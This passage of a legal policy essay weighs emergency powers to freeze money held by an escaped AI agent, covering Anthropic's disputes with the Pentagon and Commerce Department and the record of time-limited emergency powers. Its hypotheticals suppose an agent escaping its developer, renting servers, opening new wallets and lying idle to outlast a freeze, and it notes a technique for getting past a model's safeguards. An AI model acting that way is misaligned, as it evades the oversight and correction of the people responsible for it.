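Ackerman's proposal and the emergency bills would let the executive act before anyone else approves. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, would require a judge's approval first. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block an AI model's release or use only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

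Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department. Judges usually give the executive's view some weight in security matters, but under this draft they would not. They would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the company, its users and the public.

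Safety advocates attacked the draft within days. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not direct the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use. It would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending models over catastrophic risks, so he thought it might make blocking a model harder than it is now. Hashim thought the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, partly because the outside evaluators who check AI companies could certify themselves. But he thought its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment were better.

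An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" and said the company had advocated them since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

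Anthropic has an interest in making such orders difficult, but it has also recently faced contested ones. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* reports that on 26 March a federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction in its dispute with the Defense Department, which had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Commerce Department's order in June took two of the company's models offline.

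The court-first procedure would not work for a freeze, because an agent can empty a wallet while a government lawyer is still drafting the petition. The damage threshold is also a poor fit, since an agent quietly renting servers may have escaped its developer long before anyone can prove an imminent billion-dollar loss. The standard of review is more useful. A judge who hears the case a few days after the freeze could decide the facts without deference, as long as the law also requires the judge to weigh the danger of releasing the funds.

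### What a frightened legislature would do

An approval vote is a weak check if legislators approve whatever the president asks for. Ackerman concedes that the first vote after an attack will almost certainly pass, so he relies on later votes, when fear has faded and the threshold has risen. As evidence that some legislators would dissent, he cites the Congress that passed the USA PATRIOT Act by huge margins after September 2001. In that Congress, 115 House members sided with the American Civil Liberties Union on at least 80 per cent of the 15 issues it scored. At the highest threshold, 88 House members would be enough to block an extension.

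Voting against an emergency is harder than voting for civil liberties in ordinary times, so those scores may overstate the resistance. The ARTICLE ONE Act offers weaker protection against the same problem, because it never requires more than a simple majority. A party that holds the White House and both chambers could renew an emergency every year for as long as it stayed in power, though it would have to do so in public.

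Freezing money may also provoke less opposition than detaining people. Ackerman expected the representatives of a targeted minority to resist abuses against it. The people caught up in a mistaken AI freeze might be a few suppliers and customers scattered across the country, with no common representative. Congress would vote on the emergency as a whole without seeing the evidence about any particular wallet, so a judge would have to protect these people. Ackerman's plan to compensate innocent detainees in full would also suit frozen accounts, since it helps people who have no political influence and makes careless orders expensive.

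### When the votes are not there

A divided legislature could make the opposite mistake and let a necessary freeze lapse. Ackerman replies that repeated attacks would produce the majorities needed to continue. This argument is stronger for terrorism than for an escaped AI system, because idle copies of an agent carry out no attacks, and a successful freeze makes them even quieter. By the seventh month, 21 senators might sincerely believe that the danger had passed when the system was only waiting.

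Ackerman himself dislikes limits that apply regardless of events. Poland's constitution allows an emergency of up to 90 days and a single extension of 60 days, after which the emergency must end even if the crisis continues. He calls such a gap between law and reality "an invitation to lawlessness". The ARTICLE ONE Act's ban on new declarations creates a milder version of the same risk. If Congress missed the 30-day deadline because of an unrelated dispute, the president could not declare another emergency over the same escaped system until the next presidential term. Congress could still pass a new law, but that would be hard if it were deadlocked.

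Supporters of strict limits can answer that the government need not rely on the emergency power alone for months. In the first 30 days, it could ask a court for an ordinary order over the wallets it has identified. Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, the end of an emergency does not affect legal proceedings already under way. If the power then lapsed, the government would mainly lose the ability to freeze new wallets without asking a judge. That loss could be serious if the agent was still opening them, which is a good reason to make the approval vote quick and hard to obstruct.

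### Ways round a strict limit

Strict limits give officials a reason to look for ways around them. A law that Trump used to take control of the police in Washington, D.C., limited his control to 30 days unless Congress extended it. Goitein writes that as the deadline approached, Trump said he would declare a national emergency to keep control if Congress did not extend it. None of the 137 statutory powers that such a declaration makes available covers the city's police.

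Ackerman expects this kind of behaviour, and on this point he is closer to Posner and Vermeule than his conclusions suggest. He doubts that written definitions will restrain a president during a panic, because "lawyers are cheap" and can stretch the words to fit. He still wants the definitions, combined with repeated votes. Legislators may accept a strained legal argument at one vote, but its weakness gives hesitant members a respectable reason to vote no at the next.

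The effect of the bans on redeclaring an emergency can depend heavily on their wording. Suppose Congress refuses to extend a freeze, and a month later investigators find a modified copy of the same agent with a new wallet. The president will call it a new emergency, and the wallet's owner will say the circumstances are the same. Cohen's wording, "substantially the same circumstances", helps the owner a little. Ackerman avoids the question by lowering the threshold gradually. If an emergency ended when it needed 80 per cent, a new one would also need 80 per cent, falling to 70 after two months and then to 60. The government could still respond to a real second incident, but it could not avoid the higher threshold by calling the same emergency a new one.

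Ackerman admits that Congress can also repeal the whole framework by simple majority. He thinks an attempt to do so in the middle of a crisis would alarm the public and prompt the courts to look harder at whatever followed, though he offers no guarantee. He notes that Roman dictators were limited to six months in office with no renewal, and by his account about ninety served over three centuries without one overstaying. But the Romans appointed a temporary outsider, and the consul who made the appointment could not choose himself. A finance minister who signs a freeze will still be in office when it expires and will have strong reason to want another.

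## The case against any new standing power

Some opponents of a new freeze power doubt that drafting can restrain ministers for long, and argue that a government which keeps a power ready will sooner or later use it for something else. Others say the power is redundant because courts, prosecutors and banks can already stop money quickly. This second objection may persuade even people who trust ministers completely. People who see gaps in ordinary law may still prefer those gaps to a power that a later minister could abuse.

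In 2026 the US government gave both groups new evidence. Within four months it threatened Anthropic with one law and used three others against the company. Congress had passed all four before any company sold access to a large language model.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon had agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million for work with its Claude models, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. If the company refused, he threatened either to label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from military work, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross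 Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

That act dates from the Korean War, when the government used it to ration materials such as copper and aluminium. It clearly lets the government have its orders for an existing product filled before other customers' orders. Its power to make a company supply something it doesn't normally sell is much less certain, according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. He added that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behaviour.

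Strict limits on an emergency power do not stop officials from threatening to use it. Approval votes, expiry dates and court review apply only once an official signs an order. If a finance minister reminds an AI company that the ministry could freeze its accounts, the minister has signed nothing, so the company has nothing to challenge.

Anthropic refused the terms on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth posted that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Neither post cited any legal authority (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026, *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*). Hegseth signed a formal designation on 3 March, relying on a 2010 statute that Congress passed because it feared foreign attacks on military computer systems.

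The 2010 statute already had several of the safeguards that supporters of a narrow power want. It applies when an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system. The Secretary must find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The Secretary must also explain to Congress why those measures would not work. Pentagon rules also require a risk assessment from the department's intelligence chief.

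Lin found that Hegseth had recited the words about less intrusive measures without any sign that anyone had considered such measures. His six identical notices to congressional committees left out the required discussion. The risk assessment came from Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The day after the designation, Michael emailed the company, "we are very close here".

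On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI, and had given the company no chance to respond first. Nothing in the statute allowed a ban across the whole government or on all business with military contractors. The designation had no end date.

The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a separate law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged that designation in a different court, the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused on 8 April to suspend it. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September.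 Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing military work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work.

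Anthropic won under one statute and lost under another, in a dispute over much the same conduct. Opponents of a new freeze power can fairly say that it would add to the older laws rather than replace them, so an official who lost in court under one law could try another.

### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular AI model. Ten days before the order, the White House had chosen a voluntary scheme for reviewing new models and disclaimed mandatory licensing. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticises the administration for then using "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had".

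How much notice Anthropic had depends partly on what counts as notice. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had first asked the company to fix the weakness in Fable's safeguards or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. But the order took effect without a transition period, and Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

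The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Amazon, a partner of both, had reportedly found the technique for getting past the safeguards. Sacks said the technique could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic replied that it was narrow and had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government had known of these vulnerabilities before Fable's release, and that other public models had them too. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

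The legal basis became clearer on 16 June, when Bloomberg published the letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the journal's blog, finds problems with both provisions Commerce cited. One applies to military-intelligence users from listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered all foreign nationals and named no military-intelligence use. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology, but only on its export.

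Commerce therefore had to treat a conversation with Claude as an export. Under its rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer, and never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

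The department's most likely reply concerns distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay compares this with ordinary software. A skilled programmer can work backwards from a finished program towards its source code, but the export rules do not treat giving the program to a foreigner inside the country as an export. If laborious reconstruction doesn't count for software, the case for counting it for models is weak. The House apparently saw a gap too, because in January it passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

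The essay also concludes that sanctions law would have been an even weaker legal basis. IEEPA reaches some transactions that export rules do not, but it exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. OFAC also has no direct equivalent of Commerce's private letter.

A firm called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. A week later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions, 18 days after they began. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for its current and future models. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. An order about a flaw in one model thus led to continuing obligations that covered models Anthropic had not yet built.

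### Why both sides cite these events

People who think new powers are unnecessary can point out that the government took two of the world's most capable models offline within hours, without going to Congress. Supporters of a narrow statute can reply that no law specified what level of danger justified Commerce's order or set a date for it to end. The models came back online when Lutnick was satisfied. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government now has a kill switch to use on American AI labs whenever somebody finds a vulnerability.

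The events are better evidence that officials misuse powers than that existing powers are enough. Commerce's letter worked because Anthropic controlled the models and obeyed, but it would not have stopped copies running on rented servers that the company could not find.

They also suggest that refusing to pass a new law gives only limited protection against misuse, because the officials already had many older laws to use. The 2010 statute did contain limits that Lin could enforce. She first blocked the designation about four weeks after Hegseth's post, and later used the statute's definition and required findings to strike it down. Four weeks is a long wait for a business with a frozen account, but a company facing a vaguer law might have waited longer or lost.

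A new law might not be any clearer, however. Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, connect the demand for kill switches to public alarm after last summer's incidents with "rogue" AI. Six in ten American adults now see at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. Klaassen and Frazier object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use such a switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act does little to answer this objection, since it sets no standard of proof and no expiry date for its orders.

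Other critics worry that an emergency mechanism would itself create risks. In the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, a group of lawyers and technologists argued that a compulsory switch inside AI systems would not solve the problem its supporters fear and would bring new dangers for critical infrastructure. They preferred rigorous testing and secure design. A fast channel for freezing accounts would carry a similar risk. A criminal who forged an order might cut off a hospital's money, and the faster banks had to obey, the less time they would have to check the order.

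### Stopping the money with ordinary law

The runaway agent is a test of the claim that existing law is enough. Its company needs no emergency power to tell the bank to stop all payments from the company's accounts. Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have also been able to delay a payment for up to four business days when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty. But an agent that pays the agreed price for its servers may not arouse that suspicion.

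An English judge can already freeze assets without warning their holder, by telephone at night if necessary, and can make the order against "persons unknown". In the 2019 case *AA v Persons Unknown*, an insurer had paid hackers a ransom of about $950,000 in bitcoin. The insurer traced most of the coins to an exchange, and the High Court froze them there although nobody knew who the hackers were.

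American federal courts have less freedom to freeze assets. In *Grupo Mexicano* (1999), the Supreme Court held that a judge cannot freeze a defendant's unrelated assets just to secure a future damages award. The company would do better to argue that it owns what is in the wallet. An order made without notice would then last up to 14 days, unless the judge extended it or the other side agreed to a longer period. Ordinary procedure already provides a short first order followed by a hearing, which is much of what supporters of a narrow emergency power want.

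Prosecutors can ask a judge for a seizure warrant if they have probable cause to link the money to a crime. The Justice Department used one in June 2021 to recover 63.7 bitcoins of the ransom that Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, had paid the previous month. But most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind. If an agent earned its money by selling services, and no human meant it to do anything illegal, prosecutors might struggle to identify a crime.

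Stablecoin issuers can already freeze tokens. By 18 January 2027 at the latest, the GENIUS Act of 2025 will require issuers licensed under it to have that ability and to obey lawful orders from courts and authorised agencies. The act does not make an escaped AI system grounds for an order, so an official would need to find those grounds in another law.

Sanctions would supply them if a foreign government or criminal group were running the agent. If nobody were running it, OFAC would face the same problem it had with Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that the service's unchangeable programs were not property, because nobody owned or controlled them, and that OFAC therefore could not block them. Coins in a wallet look much more like property than programs do, but the government would still have to show that some foreign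 person had an interest in the coins.

Ordinary law therefore handles stolen money, known accounts and foreign operators fairly well. It is weakest where an agent has earned its own money, no human has committed a crime and nobody else has a good claim to the wallet. This gap is small, and a legislature could close most of it by letting a judge freeze funds on proof that an AI system outside anyone's control is spending them. That would require a new law, but it would not let ministers act alone. An emergency power would then save only the time it takes to reach a judge, perhaps an hour or two, which matters only if the agent is about to move its money out of reach.

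Without a new standing power, governments may be tempted to use their broadest existing laws instead. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* surveyed laws that could help the US government track and license advanced AI, and concluded that they could not support a complete system. It ranked the Defense Production Act, export controls and IEEPA as the most useful. Officials used or threatened to use the first two against Anthropic in 2026.

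### Breaking the law openly

Opponents still have to say what an official should do if ordinary law fails and the agent is about to escape with its money. One answer is the extra-legal measures model, which Oren Gross, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, proposed in *Chaos and Rules*, a 2003 article in the Yale Law Journal. Under it, an official who sincerely believes that only an illegal act can prevent a catastrophe may commit it, but must then publicly admit the act and explain the reasons for it.

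The public decides afterwards whether to ratify the act. It can ratify through a law that indemnifies the official, a pardon, a decision not to prosecute, a jury's refusal to convict or re-election. If it does not, the official may face prosecution, a lawsuit or impeachment. Ratification excuses only that act and gives later officials no new statutory power, so they have to take the same personal risk.

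American law once treated naval officers roughly this way. In 1799 Captain George Little seized a Danish ship, the *Flying Fish*, as it sailed from a French port. President John Adams's government had told him to stop such ships, but the statute covered only ships sailing to French ports. The Supreme Court held Little personally liable in 1804, and in 1807 Congress passed a law to cover what he owed. The shipowner won compensation, and the navy gained no wider power to seize ships.

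The usual objection to Gross is that he gives officials a licence to break the law. Frightened voters may forgive almost anything, and an official who expects forgiveness risks little. Gross replies that officials facing a catastrophe will act whether or not the law allows it, so the practical choice is between open lawbreaking and a strained reading of some existing law. He thinks a strained reading does more lasting harm because later officials can rely on it in ordinary times. Officials who are unsure whether the public will ratify their actions should also hesitate unless they are sure the danger is real.

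The events of 2026 support Gross's worry about strained readings, but they also expose a weakness in his remedy, which depends on officials admitting that they acted illegally. Trump and Hegseth acted openly and cited no law, yet neither admitted doing anything illegal, and the Pentagon produced a legal justification within days. An official who can find a lawyer to defend the action has little reason to confess.

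Unlike Captain Little, an official who wants to freeze money needs a private firm to carry it out. A bank that blocks a customer's money without a lawful order may be liable for breach of contract, and its lawyers will probably refuse until they see one. Gross was writing about public officials, who choose their own risk. His reply could be extended to banks, since the legislature could indemnify them later, but a bank with an hour to decide cannot count on that.

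Congress has protected private firms in this way before. In 2008 it shielded telephone companies from lawsuits over their help with warrantless surveillance after the September 2001 attacks. The surveillance had begun in secret, so it was not a fair test of Gross's model. But the same statute also gave the government continuing authority for much of that surveillance, and Congress has renewed that authority repeatedly. The 1933 banking law had likewise ratified past action and granted a wider power. To get the result Gross wanted, a legislature would have to excuse the freeze without authorising future freezes.

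## Do time limits bring emergency powers to an end?

Supporters of a narrow freeze power expect an expiry date to end it, or at least to make the government argue for keeping it. Opponents of any new power expect officials to renew it out of habit. Governments have put expiry dates on emergency powers over money, trade and securities for decades, so both expectations can be checked against past cases.

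### The one-year limit on American emergencies

Presidents have kept dozens of emergencies in force through yearly notices under the National Emergencies Act (NEA). The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations between November 1979 and 24 June 2026. By a count from that list, 47 of the emergencies were in force on 24 June, and the median one dated from April 2015, more than 11 years earlier. For six other declarations, all over a year old, the list records neither a renewal nor an end. Including them raises the total to 53 and lowers the median age to about seven and a half years.

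At least 42 of the 47 emergencies rest on IEEPA. Casey and colleagues counted 46 IEEPA emergencies still running in September 2025, up from 39 in January 2024, and say such emergencies often last nearly a decade. President Trump last continued the oldest, President Carter's emergency over Iran, on 5 November 2025, almost 45 years after Iran released the American hostages.

The time limit is weak because the president can renew an emergency alone and without new evidence. On 24 March 2026 Trump continued four emergencies, over South Sudan, cyberattacks, Russia and the American trade deficit. The notices begin two pages apart in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

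Trump declared the trade-deficit emergency in April 2025 to justify tariffs. By the time he renewed it, the Supreme Court had ruled that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, and he had ended those he imposed under it. Similarly, President Obama ended the main provisions of the 2003 emergency order on Iraq in 2014 but left the emergency in place, and Trump continued it again in May 2026.

Only five emergencies on the list seem to have ended because nobody renewed them. One of these, declared in 2000, protected Russian government property connected with a uranium deal. It expired in June 2013, but a year earlier Obama had declared a new emergency that protected the same property. According to the Brennan Center, an emergency over Iranian oil also lapsed for two months in 2018, because one renewal came early and the next came late. Trump then continued it as usual.

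A long emergency can be legitimate. North Korea still has nuclear weapons, for example, and Congress has often told presidents to use IEEPA against particular targets. But a yearly deadline should make someone check whether the threat persists, and the renewal procedure doesn't require anyone to do so. Some of the experts Casey and colleagues cite call renewal pro forma.

Presidents are declaring emergencies more often. They averaged about seven per four-year term between 1981 and January 2025, according to a New York Times analysis carried by The Spokesman-Review. The Brennan Center lists 11 in the first year or so of Trump's second term. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) cites Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

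### Thirty-seven orders in a row

Some American agencies work under much shorter limits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, can suspend trading in a company's shares "for a period not exceeding ten days" if it thinks the public interest and the protection of investors require it. The SEC does not have to give notice or hold a hearing. A suspension works much like a freeze, because investors still own their shares but cannot trade them.

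In November 1973 the SEC suspended trading in Canadian Javelin, a company it suspected of issuing misleading press releases, and it kept reissuing the order until January 1975. Three months later, after Canadian police began investigating possible manipulation of the share price, the SEC suspended trading again with 37 consecutive orders, which lasted from 29 April 1975 to 2 May 1976. Samuel Sloan, an investor who owned 13 shares, challenged the orders and argued his own case before the Supreme Court.

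The SEC argued that the ten-day limit on trading suspensions applied to each order separately, so it could issue another whenever it again decided that a suspension was necessary. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), Justice William Rehnquist replied that this reading would let the agency suspend trading indefinitely without ever holding a hearing. The court held that ten days was the maximum for "any single set of circumstances". Another provision of the same act allowed suspensions of up to 12 months, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The ten-day order was meant to give the SEC time to prepare those slower remedies.

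The SEC also argued that the slower remedies were inadequate, but Rehnquist pointed out that the agency had sought an injunction against Canadian Javelin during the first series of orders and approved another lawsuit during the second.

All nine justices in *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Sloan* agreed on the result, but not on how clear the law was. Justice Blackmun thought Congress might have given the SEC some power to issue successive orders, because Congress had known about the practice in 1964 and seemed to accept it. A drafter can avoid that argument by stating in the law that an official may not repeat an order on the same facts.

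The court ruled two years after the last order expired. It heard the case anyway because orders this short would always end before a judge could rule on them. The owner of a wallet frozen for ten days would face the same problem, so a freeze law should let people challenge an order after it has expired, at least to claim compensation or prevent a repeat.

The SEC has a separate power to issue market-wide emergency orders, which Congress capped at 30 days including any extension. In September 2008 the agency banned short selling, or betting that a price will fall, in the shares of financial companies. The ban ended on 8 October, within the cap. The SEC later made a related rule on the delivery of shares permanent, but through ordinary rule-making, where the public could comment.

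### Reporting orders that Treasury can renew

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that fights money laundering, has a power with a time limit much like the SEC's but a very different record. Its geographic targeting orders make businesses in a named area report transactions they would not normally have to report, but do not freeze anything. An order can last 180 days, three times the limit Congress originally set, and the statute expressly allows renewal. To renew an order, Treasury need only find again that there are reasonable grounds to think the extra reporting is necessary.

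In early 2016 FinCEN ordered title insurers in Manhattan and Miami to identify the people behind shell companies that bought expensive homes without a mortgage. It kept renewing the orders for nearly ten years, adding cities and lowering the price at which a sale had to be reported. FinCEN finished a permanent nationwide rule in 2024, but later postponed its start and renewed the orders again in autumn 2025.

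In March 2025 FinCEN used the same power near the Mexican border. It told cheque cashers, money transmitters and similar firms in 30 ZIP codes to report cash transactions above $200, when the usual threshold is $10,000. Firms in Texas and California sued, saying the paperwork could put them out of business, and federal judges in San Antonio and San Diego blocked enforcement against the plaintiffs. When the order expired in September, FinCEN issued another, which ran into March 2026. The new order raised the threshold to $1,000 but also covered parts of Arizona.

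The lawsuits may have helped raise the threshold, but the 180-day limit only determined when FinCEN had to sign the next order. Congress gave the SEC and FinCEN similar powers to act quickly for a short period, but only FinCEN's statute provides for renewal. Sloan's argument would therefore not help a cheque casher in Texas, who has to challenge the reasons for an order instead of its length.

### When the law itself has an end date

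A sunset clause in a statute should be harder to get round, since only the legislature can remove it. The Global Magnitsky Act of 2016 lets the president freeze the assets of foreigners involved in serious human rights abuses or corruption. The act was due to expire in December 2022. In April of that year, six weeks after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Congress voted almost unanimously to repeal the end date, as part of a law mainly about trade with Russia and Belarus.

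Supporters of sunset clauses could call this a partial success, because Congress had to act and did. But it gave up all its later chances to review the act, at a time when few members would have wanted to appear lenient towards Russia. A clause that allowed only fixed-term renewals might have discouraged Congress from making the act permanent, although Congress can repeal such a clause too.

Letting the Magnitsky Act expire would probably have changed little. In December 2017 Trump declared an emergency over human rights abuse and corruption, using IEEPA as well as the act. That emergency is still in force, so the president could have kept the same people's assets frozen under IEEPA alone.

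This has happened with export controls. When the Export Administration Act lapsed in 1976, President Ford used an earlier power to keep the controls going. After IEEPA replaced that power, presidents declared new emergencies for the same purpose. The Brennan Center lists six declarations entitled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations": one each in 1983, 1984, 1990 and 2001, and two in 1994. Congress passed a permanent export-control law in 2018, but Trump continued the 2001 emergency again in August 2025.

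A mostly fair defence of these declarations is that Congress wanted export controls and had merely failed to pass the next bill in time. But a president could do the same if Congress had let a law lapse on purpose, because IEEPA does not distinguish a deliberate lapse from a missed deadline.

### The 150-day tariffs of 2026

Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 is the best recent test of a time limit that only the legislature can extend. Congress passed it in response to Richard Nixon's 1971 import surcharge, according to Lawfare. It lets a president impose tariffs of up to 15 per cent to deal with "fundamental international payments problems". The tariffs end after 150 days "unless such period is extended by Act of Congress".

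No president used Section 122 for half a century. Trump announced a 10 per cent surcharge on imports under it on 20 February 2026, the day the Supreme Court rejected his IEEPA tariffs (Congressional Research Service, *Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974*, 2026). He said the next day that he would raise the rate to 15 per cent, but it was still 10 per cent when the surcharge expired.

Opponents argued that an ordinary trade deficit, in which a country buys more goods abroad than it sells, is not the kind of payments problem that Section 122 covers. On 7 May the Court of International Trade agreed by two votes to one, but its injunction protected only Washington state and the two companies that had sued. The judges found that the other 23 states in the case lacked standing, meaning a sufficient stake in it, according to E&E News' *Trade court rules Trump’s replacement tariffs illegal*.

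The government appealed at once and obtained a temporary stay of the injunction (Semmel and Braverman, 2026). On 11 June the appeals court let the government continue collecting the tariffs while the case went on, because it thought the government was likely to win (AP, 2026). The tariffs ran for their full 150 days before the appeals court gave a final ruling. Like the SEC's ten-day orders, they expired too soon for the courts to finish reviewing them.

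Congress did not extend the tariffs. Even some of Trump's allies had doubts about writing them into law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tariffs Are Becoming Congress’s Problem* (2026). Wiseman (2026), in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*, thought an extension unlikely so close to the midterm elections, with voters unhappy about the cost of living. Axios' *Trump signals new tariffs plan. Here's how Section 122 works* (2026) had pointed out in February that a president could in theory get round the deadline by letting the tariffs lapse, declaring a second payments emergency and starting another 150 days. Section 122 does not clearly forbid this, so a court would have had to decide whether the reasoning in *Sloan* applied.

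The Section 122 tariffs expired at 12:01 a.m. on 24 July, and new tariffs of 10 to 12.5 per cent took effect at the same moment on 60 trading partners, which supply 99 per cent of American imports. Wiseman and Anderson (2026), in *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries*, report that the government relied instead on Section 301 of the same act, which deals with unfair trade practices. It accused the 60 partners of failing to enforce bans on goods made with forced labour. The deadline ended the government's use of Section 122, but many importers kept paying at least as much as before.

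The limit still had some effect. Section 122 lets a president act without an investigation, whereas Section 301 requires a finding against particular countries. The government had to name a practice it objected to and propose the tariffs in June, about a month before they began. Some countries tightened their enforcement in the meantime. But the new tariffs had no 150-day limit, and the law behind them had already survived court challenges in the president's first term.

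A drafter could not easily have prevented the switch. Liu (2026) identifies six legal tools, including Section 122, that could support tariffs without IEEPA. Congress had set a firm deadline in one law but left several others available for much the same purpose.

### Research on sunset clauses

Legal scholars have studied sunset clauses mainly in counter-terrorism laws. They usually follow a clause from the first debate through each renewal, and ask whether legislators had better information than before and whether they changed anything. John Ip, a law professor at the University of Auckland, compared several countries this way in *Sunset Clauses and Counterterrorism Legislation* (2013). The method gives detailed histories of only a few laws, and it cannot show what would have happened to the same law without an end date.

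Time limits have had mixed results. After September 2001, Canada let police arrest people to prevent a terrorist attack and let judges compel testimony about terrorism. Both powers would expire after five years unless both houses of Parliament voted to extend them. The authorities had hardly used them by February 2007, when the opposition parties outvoted a minority government and the powers lapsed. A later government brought them back in 2013, with a new end date.

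Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings in November 1974, initially for six months. It then renewed or replaced the law for a quarter of a century, until the Terrorism Act 2000 made many of the powers permanent.

In Australia, the sunset clause led to a serious review, which Parliament partly ignored. A 2003 law let the domestic intelligence service question and detain people who might have information about terrorism, and it was due to expire after three years. A parliamentary committee examined how the service had used the power and recommended extending it until 2011, but Parliament extended it until 2016.

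In *Snoozing Democracy* (2016), legal scholars Antonios Kouroutakis and Sofia Ranchordás consider the political effect of an end date. A legislature may accept a harsh measure more readily if it is supposed to be temporary. If later legislatures keep extending it, the end date will have helped create a lasting power that might not have passed without it. Ranchordás has also argued that a sunset clause should come with an evaluation, so that legislators have evidence when they vote.

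This weakens the case for a narrow freeze power, because its supporters' best argument is that it would not last. But the research doesn't show that end dates are useless. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 expired after two years, as Parliament had planned. By then the danger had visibly receded, and ministers didn't need those powers to order another lockdown, because they had imposed the earlier ones mainly under a 1984 public health law that had no end date.

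### Which limits held

The American limits compare as follows. A fallback is another legal power that the government could use to keep a similar measure going.

| Power and time limit | Who could extend it | New facts needed? | Fallback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEA emergency, one year | The president | No | Not needed | 47 in force in June 2026, with a median age of 11 years |
| SEC trading suspension, ten days | Nobody | Yes, for another order | Longer suspension after a hearing | The Supreme Court ruled against the SEC after 37 orders |
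| FinCEN reporting order, 180 days | Treasury | No | Not needed | Nearly ten years of orders on house purchases |
| Global Magnitsky Act, six years | Congress | No | IEEPA | Congress repealed the end date |
| Export Administration Act, various dates | Congress | No | IEEPA | The act lapsed but the controls continued |
| Section 122 tariffs, 150 days | Congress | No | Section 301 | The tariffs expired on time and similar ones replaced them |

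Who can extend an emergency power seems to matter more than the length of its time limit. FinCEN's 180-day orders and the president's one-year emergencies both lasted for many years because the official who wanted the power could also extend it. Trump could not extend the Section 122 tariffs himself, and they ended on the day the law specified.

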